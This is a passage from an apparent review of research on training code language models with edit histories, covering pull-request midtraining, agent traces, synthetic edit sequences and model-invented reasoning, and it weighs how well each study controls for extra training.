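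### How much remains after fine-tuning

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) puts the parts of each pull request in the order an AI agent would need them. The problem report comes first, then the files to change, and then the edits from each commit. The training set has 68.6 billion tokens in this form. The table shows how many SWE-bench Verified problems two Qwen2.5 models solved with and without midtraining on this data. The researchers fine-tuned the models on either a small public collection of agents' work or a larger set of about 18,500 successful attempts.

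| Model size | Fine-tuning data | No midtraining | With pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Small collection | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| 72 billion | Small collection | 38.0% | 46.4% |
| 32 billion | Larger set | 53.0% | 54.1% |
| 72 billion | Larger set | 56.6% | 58.2% |

After the stronger fine-tuning, midtraining on the pull requests raised scores by less than 2 points. Midtraining on only the 41.9 billion tokens from Python projects gave scores of 52.9 and 56.5 percent, about the same as no midtraining. A far smaller number of agents' attempts was evidently enough for the models to learn much of what they could learn from the pull requests.

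An experiment at Nvidia supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues published a midtraining recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that includes whole repositories, pull requests, commit histories and system logs. A tenth of the mixture is agent traces, which are records of AI agents reading files, running tests and recovering from failures. The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model after identical fine-tuning. SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench contains command-line tasks.

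| Midtraining | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 55.9% | 22.9% |
| 100 billion tokens, no agent traces | 60.5% | 57.1% | 18.5% |
| 100 billion tokens, with agent traces | 63.5% | 59.6% | 25.1% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be due to chance, so the people's code and its history may have added nothing to the two SWE-bench scores. The code and history helped somewhat more when the researchers ran the model in six agent programs. The average score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 48.1 to 49.9 percent without the traces, and to 59.8 percent with them.

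The recipe also contains the most complete histories in any of these studies. Each of its 377,618 code-evolution documents gives the first state of a file, every later commit from oldest to newest, and the final state. The median document has three commits, and the longest has 59.

Singhal and colleagues tested this kind of data by training two models on 10 billion tokens each. Code-evolution documents and similar records of changes made up half of one model's data and none of the other's. They then evaluated both models on LoCoDiff, in which a model has to write the final version of a file from its commit history. The model trained on records of changes reproduced 29.8 percent of the files exactly, compared with 1.3 percent for the other model.

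But the test has nearly the same form as the training documents, so the result shows only that the model learned to track a long series of changes. Singhal and colleagues found that scores on LoCoDiff did not reliably predict how well a model would do after fine-tuning.

### Inventing a history

Commits show how programmers save their code, which may not be how they write it. *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2024) gives this as one reason to generate edits from finished programs instead of using commits.

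LintSeq deletes lines from a program in steps until the file is empty. If it deletes `import re`, a linter, which is a tool that finds errors in code without running it, flags the later lines that use the missing library, and LintSeq deletes those too. Reversing the order of the deletions gives a series of insertions that builds the program. In this example, the import and the lines that need it appear in the same edit, so a model that writes this way can add the import when the code first requires it.

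Piterbarg and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 88,900 programs, either as whole files or as five edit sequences per program, for the same number of training steps. Across four models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, training on edit sequences raised the average score by 2.3 points on HumanEval and by 1.1 to 4.3 points on three other sets of programming problems.

The order of the edits mattered. When the researchers deleted lines at random without the linter, two smaller models solved 4.5 and 6.0 percent of the HumanEval problems, compared with 6.4 and 8.4 percent with it. These edit histories contain no mistakes or deletions, and programmers probably didn't write the programs in these orders. The benefit therefore seems to come from dividing a program into sensible parts rather than from examples of revision.

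Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, had a language model invent the reasoning as well. They gave Qwen3-30B about 300,000 finished GitHub projects, and for each one it wrote a task description, a plan, and the thoughts and actions of imaginary agents that read and write the files. For a small calculator program, the plan might be to write the arithmetic functions first and then the script that uses them. The researchers then replaced the model's text for every file with the real code, so each history ends in the real project.

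They then trained three versions of Llama 3 8B on 20 billion tokens each. The training data differed only in 12 percent, which contained the projects as plain code for one version, as invented histories for another, and as invented histories with improved reasoning for the third.

| Test | Plain code | Invented histories | With improved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 34.8% | 36.6% | 37.2% |
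| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.2% | 34.5% | 36.5% |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.4% | 31.1% | 30.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| APTBench (skills that agents need) | 29.0% | 30.1% | 29.7% |

Most of the gains are small. On HumanEval, the first and last columns differ by four problems out of 164. A model trained without these projects scored 16.5 percent on HumanEval, so adding the plain code helped far more than turning it into histories.

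For web text, the thoughts that GPT-4o-mini invented for Ruan and colleagues had a larger effect, and they helped more than a large amount of additional human text. The model trained with the thoughts scored 25.4 percent on competition mathematics. A model trained without them, on the same 480 million tokens repeated about 16 times, scored 5.7 percent. Another model, trained on 8 billion tokens of new pages instead, scored 11.2 percent.

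The size of that gain depended partly on whether the model could reason during the test as it had in training. Special markers had separated the thoughts from the page in training, and the score fell to 20.3 percent when the researchers prevented the model from reasoning between those markers in the test.

Only *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (2025) compares training on real histories with training on finished programs or invented histories. Its data come from Pencil Code, a website where students learn to program, and include their edits and repeated attempts. Models trained on the real histories predicted students' behavior better than models trained on either alternative. The study also reports that training on edits can help a model produce the finished programs. But its main purpose was to model how students behave, and a model that does this well should also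 reproduce their mistakes.

### Isolating the effect of history

Some of the gains could come from additional training. Zhu and colleagues trained their pull-request models on at least 17 billion more tokens than the model without pull requests, and the models in *daVinci-Dev* processed tens of billions more. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try using the same number of tokens for longer pretraining or fine-tuning.

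Training on histories written by another model may also transfer that model's knowledge. Qwen3-30B is newer and larger than the Llama model trained on its histories, and GPT-4o-mini is far more capable than the 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on its generated thoughts. In *daVinci-Dev*, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote the commit messages and summarised each pull request, so even those records are not purely human.

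Ruan and colleagues had the small model write its own thoughts over several rounds, which addresses this objection. They used the same pages in every round and retrained the model from the same starting point, so the improvement from one round to the next must have come from better thoughts.

A controlled experiment would train one model on finished files and another on the same files with their histories, using the same number of tokens for each. Matching both the files and the token budget is difficult because histories are longer. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, the average project had about 4,900 tokens as plain code and 12,100 as a history with improved reasoning. Their budget of 2.4 billion tokens covered all the plain code about 1.6 times, but only two-thirds of those histories. The model trained on the histories did slightly better even though it saw fewer projects.

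Researchers could compare a model trained on real edit histories with two models trained on the finished files. One of these would use its remaining training budget to train on the same files again, and the other would use it to train on new files. A third comparison model could train on invented histories of the same length as the real ones, to show whether the programmers' actual edits matter. After identical post-training, all the models would take tests that don't resemble an edit history, such as writing a program from a description.

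The table shows how close the existing comparisons come.

| Comparison | Same finished texts | Same amount of training | Real history | No text from another model in the history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piterbarg and colleagues, edits or whole files | Yes | Same number of steps | No | Yes |
| Zeng and colleagues, histories or plain code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ruan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's thoughts or plain text | Yes | Yes | No | No |
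| Singhal and colleagues, 10-billion-token runs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues, pull requests or no midtraining | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *daVinci-Dev*, pull requests or no midtraining | No | No | Yes | No |

The studies with the best controls used invented histories. They show that presenting the same finished text as a series of steps can help, but they do not show that real drafts would help more. The studies of real histories do not establish whether training on the same amount of finished code would have worked as well.

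### What both kinds of history leave out

A commit shows what a programmer changed, but not how they found the problem. They may have searched a dozen files and suspected the wrong function first. *daVinci-Dev* makes this point about commit histories, but its own reconstruction cannot fully recover these steps. It treats the files that the pull request changed as the ones the developer needed, so in the resulting text the developer goes directly to the right files every time.

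A model trained only on successful searches may not handle irrelevant files correctly. To correct this, Zhu and colleagues included files and passages that another model had wrongly selected in their fine-tuning data, so that their model would learn to leave them alone. This raised the share of problems it solved from 27.4 to 30.6 percent.

Failed attempts are also often missing from commit histories, partly because of squash-and-merge. The histories from Zeng and colleagues have no failed attempts because the imaginary agents write each file once, in its final form. The retry data in the arithmetic experiments did include wrong steps followed by corrections, and models benefited from seeing them.

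The way researchers choose invented thoughts can make them still less realistic. Let x be the finished code and z a possible thought before it. Zeng and colleagues look for the thought that makes the code most probable:

z* = argmax_z log p(x | z)

The thought "I will now write `return sum(numbers) / len(numbers)`" would score very well because it contains the answer. But a programmer who had this thought would already have worked out the code. As the search continued, the thoughts grew longer and the code became easier to predict.

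Ruan and colleagues use a different rule when their small model writes its own thoughts. The model proposes several, and a program picks one at random, with chances proportional to this weight:

w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x)

p(z) is the probability of the thought before the model has seen the text that follows, so it lowers the score of thoughts that give that text away. Dividing by q(z | x), the probability that the model proposes the thought after seeing that text, keeps obvious thoughts from being chosen merely because the model proposes them often. This rule favours thoughts that a writer could plausibly have had, but no one has compared the chosen thoughts with what the writers of those pages were thinking.

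Nearly all of this evidence is about code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For other writing, researchers have few detailed histories and less reliable ways to measure improvement. When Le and colleagues fine-tuned a model on logs of five research papers, human raters preferred the original model's text. Wikipedia's full edit history is large enough for a much better test. Researchers could train one model on the latest articles and another on the same articles with their earlier versions, then have both write new articles and count the false statements.
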